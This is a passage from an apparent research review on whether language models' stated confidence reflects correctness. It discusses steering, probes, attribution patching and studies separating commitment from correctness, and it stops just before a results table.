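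| Instruction-tuned model | ECE before / after | Mean squared error before / after | Lowest possible after a uniform shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 / 0.037 | 0.084 / 0.024 | 0.062 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 / 0.033 | 0.159 / 0.021 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 / 0.107 | 0.167 / 0.035 | 0.037 |

In Llama and Mistral, steering improved the ratings more than any uniform shift could have, so estimates for individual questions did reach the output. In Qwen, lowering every rating by the same amount would have worked about as well as steering.

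Even in Llama and Mistral, a probe trained on graded answers supplies the question-specific information from outside the generation process. The same method could make a model state tomorrow's chance of rain if a weather forecast supplied the targets, so the repair doesn't show that the model could use the accuracy signal on its own.

### Components that inflate ratings

Zhao and colleagues started from the rating and worked backwards. They used Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, NQ-open and PopQA, a dataset of over 14,000 simple factual questions. In each conversation, they replaced the model's confident wrong answer with the correct one, and kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high over low ratings.

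To find the responsible components, they used a form of *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of many patches without running each one. For a connection from component a to component b, the estimated contribution to the rating preference L is

score(a → b) = average of [∂L/∂(input of b)] × [output of a with the wrong answer − output of a with the correct answer]

The second bracket measures how much a's output differs between the two versions, and the gradient measures how strongly a change in b's input affects the preference. Zhao and colleagues averaged the gradient over five steps between the two versions, because a gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important component.

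A small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. Keeping 3,000 of about 528,000 connections in Qwen preserved more than 70% of the difference in rating preference. Removing the top 3,000 connections reduced the preference for high ratings by 74 to 79% across both models and two datasets. In Qwen, the main components were MLPs in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, they were two attention heads in the middle layers and several MLPs in the middle and late layers. Some early MLPs also had high scores, but changing them individually had no effect.

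Eight of Qwen's ten highest-ranked components on PopQA also ranked in the top ten on both other datasets. Zhao and colleagues see this overlap as evidence of a general mechanism for overconfidence. The shared late components could also be the parts of the network that produce all ratings, accurate or not, but none of the same ten ranked in the top ten in cases where the correct answer *raised* confidence, which counts against this alternative. The components may therefore be specific to certain changes in confidence, but they don't detect errors, since swapping in another wrong answer lowered the rating almost as much as swapping in the correct one.

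Some of the inflation may come from the format of the conversation. In experiments on six open-weight models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* finds that confidence in an answer is up to 26% higher when it is presented as the model's own than when it is presented as the user's. Presenting the model's answer as user input reduced overconfidence. The answer is identical in both formats, so the extra confidence cannot carry any information about correctness. Zhao and colleagues always placed the answer in the model's own turn, including the substituted ones, so this bias doesn't explain why substitution lowered confidence, but it could have raised all their ratings.

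### Did the ratings become more informative?

Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the ratings through the top ten components. Mean ablation replaced each component's output at the rating position with its average from the correct-answer versions. Steering subtracted α times the average difference between the two versions. The table shows some of the PopQA results.

| Intervention | Llama 3.2 3B: ECE / Brier | Qwen2.5 3B: ECE / Brier |
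|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 / 0.495 | 0.492 / 0.430 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 / 0.146 | 0.111 / 0.130 |
| Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.020 / 0.161 | 0.145 / 0.146 |
| Steering, α = 0.8 | 0.031 / 0.163 | 0.170 / 0.170 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 / 0.161 | 0.295 / 0.244 |

The paper gives no AUROC, but Qwen's ECE and Brier score suggest how steering changed its ratings. Without intervention, Qwen's average rating was 66% and its ECE was 0.492, which implies an accuracy of about 17%. At α = 0.8, the strongest steering shown, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.170. A model that is right 17% of the time would get the same scores by rating every answer at 0%, so the steering had almost certainly pushed nearly all of Qwen's ratings to zero.

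Llama's best ECE probably has a similar explanation. A constant rating of 20% from a model with 20% accuracy would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.160, close to the values under mean ablation. The scores from steering at 0.6 and 0.8 also fit a nearly constant rating and an accuracy of about 20%. A more accurate model with informative ratings could have the same scores, but that would be quite a coincidence.

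Llama's ratings were best calibrated under mean ablation but more informative under steering at 0.5. Going from steering to ablation improved the ECE from 0.063 to 0.018 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Accuracy, whatever its value, is the same in both cases, so resolution must have fallen, meaning the ratings became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Moderate steering looks more promising. For Qwen, a constant rating of 17% would have a Brier score of 0.141, and steering at 0.5 reached 0.130 despite its remaining calibration error, so the steered ratings separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Subtracting a fixed vector adds no information about individual answers, but it could move ratings away from the top of the scale, where they can't differ much, and reveal differences that a strong bias had hidden. However, the original ratings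 may have ranked the answers equally well, and we can't tell without the AUROC before and after steering.

The better calibration didn't require changing the network's internals. Zhao and colleagues also tested Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve from stated ratings to accuracy. On Llama's PopQA ratings, it lowered the ECE from 0.568 to 0.008, which is better than either intervention achieved. Although Platt scaling needs graded answers to fit the curve, it leaves the order of the ratings unchanged (or reverses it, if the fitted slope is negative), so it adds no information about which answers are right. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to outperform such methods. They treat the interventions' improvement in ECE as further evidence that their components cause overconfidence, and it does support that narrower claim.

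### Uncertainty that appears in words but not in numbers

Comparing different ways of expressing uncertainty can reveal a readout failure without a probe. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3 4B short stories about, for example, a pencil in one of three boxes. The pencil's location was certain if the story ruled out two boxes, but not if it ruled out only one. The model either completed a sentence about the object's location, answered a question where "I don't know" was allowed, or rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

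In the 300 uncertain stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the sentences, 27% of the answers with an option to abstain, and 80% of the numerical scores. The 14% excludes 61 replies that only listed the possibilities or repeated the story. The numerical test was lenient, since any score below the maximum of 5 counted as uncertain. In most of these stories, the model therefore had enough information to write "might" but still gave a 5.

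Mazzaccara and colleagues traced the difference using *transcoders*, networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from a small number of active features, which are often easier to interpret than the MLP's own activations. They found that certainty was the default, produced by many features active in both kinds of story. Uncertainty depended on a much smaller set. Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features reduced the share of correct uncertain sentences from 99% to 0%, whereas suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect.

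They then tripled the activity of those 20 uncertainty features in the cases the model got wrong. About 94% of the overconfident sentences became uncertain, and 30 of 82 wrong answers changed to "I don't know", but only one of 241 numerical scores fell below 5. The model had given the top score an average probability of 95% in these cases, and the features lowered the expected score too little to change the outcome.

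This is the clearest example in these studies of information that affects one kind of output but barely affects another. It fits a distorted readout, in which a strong preference for the top score overwhelms a weak uncertainty signal. But the model may have interpreted the numerical question differently. It was asked how confident it was about "the answer to the yes/no question" but wasn't given an answer to rate, so it could have given a 5 because it was sure that the location was unknown. The experiment also concerns uncertainty that follows from the story. A model can detect that a story leaves two boxes as possible locations and still be unable to detect that it has learned a false date.

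### Features linked to uncertainty and to errors

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for signs of factual errors separate from uncertainty. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They measured uncertainty as the entropy over the four options in a multiple-choice question, not as a stated rating. They called the lowest-entropy quarter of answers confident and the highest-entropy quarter uncertain.

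In Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, 700 features were more active for uncertain correct answers than for confident correct ones. Another 255 were more active for confident wrong answers than for confident correct ones, and 102 met both conditions. The 255 features are the most relevant to readout failure because they could be used to identify confident mistakes that the output probabilities don't reveal.

Classifiers trained on the error features predicted correctness at close to chance. Suppressing these features one at a time changed accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points on average. By contrast, three of the features linked to both uncertainty and errors predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. The entropy of the model's answer did slightly better, at 0.805, so these three features were no better a signal of correctness than the output probabilities.

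The model used this information less well when deciding whether to abstain. When Patel and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model chose it for 619 of 7,021 questions and answered 63.7% of the rest correctly. A classifier using the three features rejected 728 questions, leaving an accuracy of 66.0%. Based on the overall accuracy of 61.9%, the model would have correctly answered about 44% of the questions it rejected but 27% of those the classifier rejected, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some usable information therefore did not reach the decision to abstain, although the difference is much smaller than the paper's headline figure of 81% accuracy suggests, because reaching that figure requires rejecting almost half the questions.

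The weak results for the error features are not strong evidence that the model lacks a separate signal of its mistakes. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the 255 may have no connection to errors. Only 7.5% of the 255 stayed in the same category when the researchers divided answers at the median entropy instead, and most of the others then met both conditions. The suppression experiments measured accuracy and entropy, not stated confidence. A correctness signal could also be spread over many features. In a small version of GPT-2, Cho and colleagues found that no single feature explained more than 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35%.

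## Does stated confidence report correctness or commitment?

The readout-failure and capacity-limitation explanations both rest on the assumption that a confidence rating is an attempt to report how likely the answer is to be correct. Kumaran (2026) questions this assumption in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. On this third explanation, the rating reports fairly accurately how ready the model is to stand by its answer. A correctness probe would then predict correctness better than the rating because the two measure different things, even if no information were lost on the way to the output.

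### Rating an answer and standing by it

Kumaran borrowed a two-stage test from research on perceptual decisions. The model first answers a question. In a second prompt, it is given the question and its answer and rates its confidence. In a third, it is given them again and decides whether to *commit* (give the answer to the user) or *abstain*. The third prompt leaves out the rating, so the model can't base its decision on rereading it.

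Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered without written reasoning. Their questions came from SimpleQA (hard factual questions that Kumaran turned into a four-option test) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions with ten options). Four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched on) also answered questions from two harder exams, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

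The main measure is the *decision–truth gap*:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The first term measures how well low confidence identifies the answers the model later withholds, and the second measures how well high confidence identifies correct answers. Verbal confidence had an average gap of +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset, abstention prompt and rating format. The average gap for log-probability confidence, usually the calibrated probability of the chosen option, was close to zero over 23 combinations.

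The table shows both AUROCs for the four models without reasoning, using ratings in ten categories.

| Model and questions | Verbal confidence: correctness / abstention | Log-probability confidence: correctness / abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.52 / 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
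| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
| Qwen3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.67 |

Averaged over the eight rows, the two signals predict the decision almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.74 for verbal confidence and 0.73 for log-probability confidence. Verbal confidence predicts correctness less well (0.59, against 0.70 for log-probability confidence). Its gap is therefore larger mostly because it is worse at predicting correctness, and only slightly because it is better at predicting the decision. The average gap for log-probability confidence is near zero, but the gap is 0.10 or more for Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

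A model's decision to give or withhold an answer is sometimes only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. Gemma 4 31B withheld 14.1% of its correct SimpleQA answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. A confidence rating can therefore follow that decision closely and still be a poor indicator of correctness.

In the reasoning models, verbal confidence predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median AUROC gap of 0.16. GPT-OSS-120B's ratings on MMLU-Pro, for instance, predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.96 and correctness with 0.77. These models had their earlier reasoning in context both when rating the answer and when deciding whether to commit. A remark in that reasoning such as "I'm not sure about this" could have both lowered the rating and encouraged abstention.

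### Could the ratings still be estimates of correctness?

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that ratings report commitment. Suppose a model makes a noisy estimate of its chance of being correct and abstains whenever the estimate is below 70%. The estimate predicts abstention perfectly because it determines the decision, but noise limits how well it predicts correctness.

Kumaran tests this rival reading by *residualising* the ratings, which means removing the part that log-probability confidence can predict. The first step is to fit a straight line:

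rating = α + β × log-probability confidence + ε

The remainder, ε, is how far each rating lies above or below the line. If log-probability confidence captures the evidence for an answer, and the rating is that evidence plus random error, ε should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If the rating also contains a separate commitment signal, ε should predict abstention but not correctness.

In an invented example with twelve answers, the model abstains whenever its rating is below 70. The fitted line predicts a rating of 80 when log-probability confidence is 70%, and 60 when it is 30%.

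| Log-probability confidence | Rating | ε | Decision | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95 | +15 | commit | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 65 | −15 | abstain | 2 | 1 |
| 30% | 75 | +15 | commit | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 45 | −15 | abstain | 1 | 2 |

The raw ratings have an AUROC of 1 for abstention and 0.58 for correctness. The residual ε still predicts abstention perfectly, but its AUROC for correctness is exactly 0.5 because each value of ε occurs in three correct and three wrong answers.

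The real data show a similar but less clear pattern. Kumaran removed what the category ratings shared with log-probability confidence. Over the eight combinations of model and dataset without reasoning, what remained of the ratings had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. In the reverse analysis, what remained of log-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention.

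Tied ratings probably account for some of the fall to 0.49. When many answers get the same rating, ε for those answers equals a constant minus β times their log-probability confidence, so it ranks them in reverse order of that confidence. Gemma 4 31B is an extreme case: 98.6% of its numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100. For its numerical ratings, ε had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness, close to the 0.21 that would result from exactly reversing the ranking by log-probability confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.79. Category ratings vary more, so the distortion should be smaller for them, but it is in the same direction. It also lowers the AUROC for abstention, so the link between ε and the decision to abstain may be stronger than the AUROC of 0.64 indicates.

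A joint regression avoids this problem and still supports Kumaran's conclusion. It predicted correctness from category ratings, numerical ratings and log-probability confidence together. Of the variation it explained, 42 to 87% was unique to log-probability confidence and at most 13% was unique to the category ratings. On these questions, the ratings add little information about correctness beyond what the answer probabilities already contain.

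On TriviaQA, by contrast, Gemma 3 27B's ratings seemed to add some information about correctness beyond the token probabilities. Their AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.56 on SimpleQA. Some of SimpleQA's wrong options are plausible, and in three quarters of its errors there, the model chose the option most similar to the right answer. Ratings that depend on plausibility would be much less useful on such questions. Across all 46 combinations, however, the gap was no smaller where ratings predicted correctness better, so it isn't limited to question sets on which the ratings fail.

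The residual test has a deeper weakness. Its prediction that ε will not predict abstention if it is random error holds only if the error affects the rating but not the decision. If the model bases both on one mistaken estimate of correctness, ε contains the mistake and will predict abstention but not correctness. In the invented example, the table would be identical whether the 15 points came from a readiness to commit or from the model treating how familiar the answer sounds as evidence that it is true.

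The test therefore counts against the hypothesis that ratings are a noisy copy of the evidence behind the answer. The ratings could still reflect either a commitment signal or a distorted correctness signal that also governs the decision. If they reflect the distorted signal, there is at least some readout failure, because the answer probabilities contain better information about correctness than the ratings do.

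### What the activations predict

Kumaran also trained probes at the post-answer position, which earlier patching experiments had linked to the rating. At that position, the model had not yet seen an option to abstain.

For 2,000 SimpleQA answers from Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe at layer 38 predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, while a correctness probe levelled off at about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options, the decision probe reached only 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared after the model had processed the options and the answer.

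Some of the difference between 0.94 and 0.66 arises because the decision is easier to predict than correctness. The model computes its decision from the same question and answer, without random sampling, and a probe can use any features that drive that computation. Correctness depends on facts that the model may have learned wrongly. Predicting the decision this well shows that the activations largely determine what the model will do, which would be true whether its ratings reported commitment or a bad estimate of correctness.

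Kumaran compared the probes with a regression on the model's two kinds of ratings and its log-probability confidence. In Gemma 4 31B, these outward signals together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, well below the probe's, and predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. The probes gave similar results in Gemma 3 27B, with AUROCs of 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness. The combined outward signals reached only 0.65 and 0.59, but these baselines look too low, because the category ratings alone predicted the same model's SimpleQA decisions with an AUROC of 0.79. The decision probe's advantage over the outward signals in this model is probably closer to 0.16 than the reported 0.30.

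These results count against the idea that a large amount of correctness information lies hidden in the activations. In Gemma 4 31B, the category ratings score 0.52 and the correctness probe scores 0.66. But log-probability confidence also scores 0.66, so the information missing from the ratings is already available in the probabilities of the answer options. The ratings don't reflect it, which is a modest readout failure. The activations do contain information beyond these outward signals, but it is mostly about the coming decision.

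The result may not extend to other kinds of questions. It comes from linear probes at one position on four-option questions, whose wording alone barely predicted whether the model would be right. On free-response trivia, Cacioli's probe for Gemma 3 4B clearly outperformed first-token entropy, so the activations there did provide additional information about correctness. Free-response questions may vary more in difficulty, which would give a probe more to detect.

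### Steering the decision

To test whether the signal behind the ratings influences the decision, Kumaran built two steering vectors from Gemma 4 31B's post-answer activations. One was the difference between answers with high and low ratings, the other between answers with high and low log-probability confidence. The vectors overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40, so Kumaran removed the shared part from the rating vector:

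v_rating only = v_rating − (v_rating · u) u

Here u is the log-probability vector scaled to length 1. Kumaran added the result, scaled to 12% of the activation's length, to the activation at the last token of the abstention prompt, and counted abstentions over 200 answers not used to compute the vectors. Steering towards low confidence clearly raised the abstention rate. Steering towards high confidence lowered it by less, perhaps because the model normally abstained on only about 15% of answers. The part of the log-probability vector perpendicular to the rating vector also changed the decision.

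The baseline was the unsteered model, not one steered with random vectors of the same length. Some of the rise in abstention could therefore come from general disturbance, but that wouldn't explain why steering in the opposite direction lowered abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had already shown that steering along a direction based on log-probability confidence changes abstention. This result shows that something specific to the ratings can also influence the decision, but that could be a mistaken estimate of correctness rather than a commitment signal.

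Kumaran did not try the same separation in Gemma 3 27B, where the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 in the most relevant layer. The evidence that the ratings' signal has a separate causal role therefore comes from a single model.

### Is log-probability confidence a fair measure of evidence?

The residual test uses log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) supports this use. The researchers gave models that accept images simple two-choice tasks, such as picking the patch with higher contrast. They measured the difference between the logits of the two answers and checked whether it behaved like noisy evidence in standard theories of decision-making.

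In the strictest check, confidence should rise with the strength of the evidence when answers are correct and fall with it when they are wrong. This is because a noisy decision-maker facing strong evidence for one option will choose the other only if the noise is unusually large, and then usually by a narrow margin. Logit differences showed this pattern in every combination of model and perceptual task except one, where confidence in errors stayed flat. The pattern also appeared when Qwen2.5 7B judged which of two cities had more people, which it got right in only 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons. The measure can therefore work for uncertain factual knowledge too.

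For questions about blurred pictures of objects, larger logit differences still predicted correct answers, but confidence in wrong answers did not fall as the pictures became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues do not settle whether the logits stop tracking evidence here or whether blur is a poor measure of the evidence the model uses.

In the contrast task, the logit difference also predicted abstention well. Qwen2.5 7B was told to abstain unless it saw at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, though 91.2% of those were correct. Its decisions matched a simple cutoff on the logit difference in 91.6% of trials, whereas two unrelated rules that each abstained this often would agree in about 78%. So in simple tasks, the evidence for the answer may be enough to explain abstention without a separate commitment signal, even when the model is far more cautious than its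 instructions require.

Imperfections in log-probability confidence as a stand-in are unlikely to explain the residual result in the models without reasoning. If the ratings reflected evidence that log-probability confidence did not, that evidence would remain in ε and raise the AUROC of ε for correctness above 0.5.

Results from reasoning models are harder to interpret because, for multiple-choice questions, Kumaran had to measure the option probabilities near or at the end of the written reasoning, when the model had often settled on an answer. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability confidence did in four of the seven combinations where both were available, so log-probability confidence is a poor measure of the evidence in these models. Kumaran therefore removed actual correctness from the verbal ratings as well, and they kept a median of 87% of their power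 to predict abstention. But this doesn't remove the model's own estimate of whether its answer is correct, which can still predict that it commits to an answer even when the estimate is wrong. The results therefore show the decision–truth gap clearly but provide little evidence about its cause.

### Instructions and other kinds of action

Kumaran's standard abstention prompt included a warning to be very careful because some questions had no correct option, although all of these questions had one. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 15% to 3%. The median gap for category ratings was +0.16 without the warning and +0.13 with it, so the warning did not create the gap.

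The similarity between the two tasks is harder to rule out as a cause. In both, the model judges an answer labelled as its own, whereas log-probability confidence comes from the model's original choice of answer. A bias towards answers labelled as its own, for instance, could affect the rating and the decision but not the original probabilities.

If ratings express a general readiness to act on an answer, they should also predict other kinds of behaviour. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found only a loose connection in seven models. They gave the models trivia questions and a search tool to use if unsure. Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the correlation was moderate, and for a Mistral model's stated confidence it was close to zero. When the models bet on future events, they bet at most 79% of the time on the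 side that their stated or log-probability confidence favoured. Neither task asked the model to stand by an answer it had just given, so the results limit how broadly the commitment account applies more than they contradict it.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the cost of a mistake. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. A model with confidence c gains on average from answering only if c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, which gives the rule

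answer if c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least 91%. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, ten models followed the rule implied by their own stated confidence in 12 to 62% of cases, mostly because they answered when they should have abstained. Enforcing the rule for them raised every model's score, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because their stated confidence was too high.

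Changing the penalty for wrong answers is a promising way to test whether stated confidence reports correctness or commitment, because the penalty affects whether a model should commit to an answer but not whether the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, as expected if it estimates correctness. But abstention barely changed either, so the models' readiness to commit may not have changed. The test requires a model that abstains more when the penalty is higher. If its stated confidence in the same answers also fell, that would be strong evidence that stated confidence reports commitment.

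## Do probes detect correctness itself?

The strongest argument for capacity limitation is that probes, like stated confidence, may track something other than correctness. A probe trained on right and wrong answers learns whatever pattern in the activations separates the two groups. That pattern could reflect how hard the question is, whether the model recalled a stored association, or whether the model would endorse the answer if asked, all of which usually correlate with correctness. If these explain most of a probe's score, the fact that it predicts correctness better than stated confidence does doesn't show that the model represents which of its answers are wrong.

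### Question difficulty

A probe can predict success before the model has written any answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six models at the last token of each question. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference as a probe:

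w = μ_correct − μ_wrong

score = (h − μ)·w / |w|

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They computed w from TriviaQA questions and applied it without retraining to questions on other topics, including the school-level math word problems in GSM8K. They compared the probe with the model's stated chance of answering correctly and with a classifier whose only input was an embedding of the question, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models.

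| Questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0.50 to 0.91 |
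| GSM8K | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so a good score there doesn't require access to the model's activations. On birth years, cities and simple arithmetic, the probe did better for every model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations hold information about the model's own abilities that the question's text does not. That is plausible, but the text classifier used logistic regression, which fits its training data more closely than the probe's difference of averages does, and this may explain some of the classifier's losses on new topics.

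The trivia direction works well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so its failure on GSM8K does not extend to all mathematics. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the activations contain some information about success on word problems, but in a different direction. Stated confidence was mostly a poor predictor of correctness. The one exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where its ratings scored 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

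Some of the signal also reaches the models' answers. A few models replied "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and those questions had lower probe scores than the ones they answered incorrectly.

How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the question alone depends on the dataset. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. A classifier using the encoder's embedding of a question predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. One shortcut is the question's topic, because a model may be strong in science and weak in history. Another is the type of question, because guessing works better when there are only two options. A third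 is incomplete answer keys, which mark some correct answers as wrong in a predictable way.

On ParaRel, a set of factual prompts, the text classifier scored 0.826 and a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.888, so most of the probe's score was available from the question alone. When Seo, Lee and Yeo drew the training and test questions from different domains, the text classifier fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703. The probe's lead roughly doubled, from about 0.06 to 0.13, once neither could rely on recognizing the question's domain.

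Seo, Lee and Yeo treat this lead as a measure of the model's self-awareness. They assume that information about the question and information about the model add up, but the two overlap. A subject's fame, for example, is a property of the question and also a reason the model knows the answer, so subtracting the text classifier's score can remove some of the model's own signal. A larger text encoder might also find cues that the small one missed, which would shrink the lead.

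Even the remaining signal may be available from the model's output probabilities. When Llama was prompted to answer in one word, a score based on these probabilities reached 0.731 on the harder ParaRel split, slightly above the probe. Similarly, the correctness probe for Gemma 4 31B was no better than log-probability confidence on SimpleQA.

### Privileged knowledge

If probes predicted a model's correctness better from its own activations than from another model's, that would be evidence of *privileged knowledge*, meaning information about its correctness that an outside observer cannot recover.

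Xiao, Patil and colleagues (*Generalized Correctness Models*, 2026) looked for such an advantage using fine-tuned models rather than probes. They trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. One version of the predictor received only the question, and the other also received the answer. The table shows AUROC.

| Predictor | Whose answers | Question only | Question and answer |
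|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did, but it was also the stronger model, with 83.5% accuracy on MMLU against 78.3%, so it could more often tell from its own knowledge that an answer was wrong. When the predictors were not shown the answer, Qwen led by only 0.031 on its own questions and 0.006 on Llama's. The larger lead on its own questions could reflect a small benefit from self-prediction, but Xiao and colleagues found no consistent benefit across other pairs of models.

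They also compared five smaller models without any training. Qwen3 8B was the best judge of all five models' answers, but it was worse at judging its own answers (0.794) than those of the other four models (0.819 to 0.844).

Much of a model's skill at predicting its own correctness seems to be knowledge of what language models in general get wrong. Qwen3 8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.835 after training on its own record of right and wrong answers. Training on the records of eight models, with the same number of examples per model, raised this to 0.867.

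These results are strong evidence against a large self-prediction advantage in models' outputs, even after fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence about what the activations contain, because fine-tuning may not teach a model to use all the information in them.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons like these can hide privileged knowledge. The pairs of models they tested were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. If Llama's activations reveal whether Llama knows an answer, a probe on them will also predict Qwen's success quite well, because Qwen usually succeeds on the same questions. The two models' probes can then have similar scores even if each model has private information about itself.

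To test this, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on question activations from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using all the training questions. They scored the probes on the full test sets and on just the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over activations from another model in predicting its correctness. On the disagreement questions, its own activations beat the best activations from another model in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but had no advantage in mathematics.

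The factual advantage is small. In a version of the experiment that added Qwen3 32B, it averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers on TriviaQA. The probes' scores were also low. Gemma 2 9B's advantage of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, so that gap must be about 0.5. This puts the outside probe at roughly 0.50 and Gemma's own at 0.53. The same calculation puts the other models' own probes between about 0.49 and 0.57. At the best layer, Gemma's advantage rises to 0.081, but its own probe still reaches only about 0.56.

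The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Because the models usually agree, a probe on Llama's activations learns to treat signs of Llama's success as signs of Qwen's success. On disagreement questions, Llama's success always means Qwen's failure, so those signs mislead the probe. Part of the measured advantage of the probe on Qwen's activations comes from this effect rather than from extra information in those activations. The outside probe would be misled this way only if Llama's activations contained information about Llama's own success, so the result still supports privileged knowledge, but it probably overstates the amount.

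The pattern across layers fits a memory-based explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the first layers, appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. These are the layers where a model retrieves its stored facts, which differ from those of its peers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the advantage stayed near zero throughout. On GSM1K, a smaller set of school-level problems, outside probes usually did better, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems, so the estimates are noisy.

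Ashuach and colleagues recorded all activations before the model answered, so their result concerns whether a model has private information about which questions it can answer. It doesn't show whether the model has private information that a particular answer is wrong.

### Successful recall

The memory explanation suggests that a probe may detect whether the model retrieved something, rather than whether what it retrieved is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by dividing wrong answers into two kinds. In the first, the model has no information about an obscure person and may name Portland as her birthplace because it is a plausible city. In the second, the model uses a real association for the wrong relation, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two are associated in other ways.

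They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts built from Wikidata, a public database. For each answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They classed a wrong answer as *associated* if this change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

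They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows AUROC for associated errors first, then for unassociated errors.

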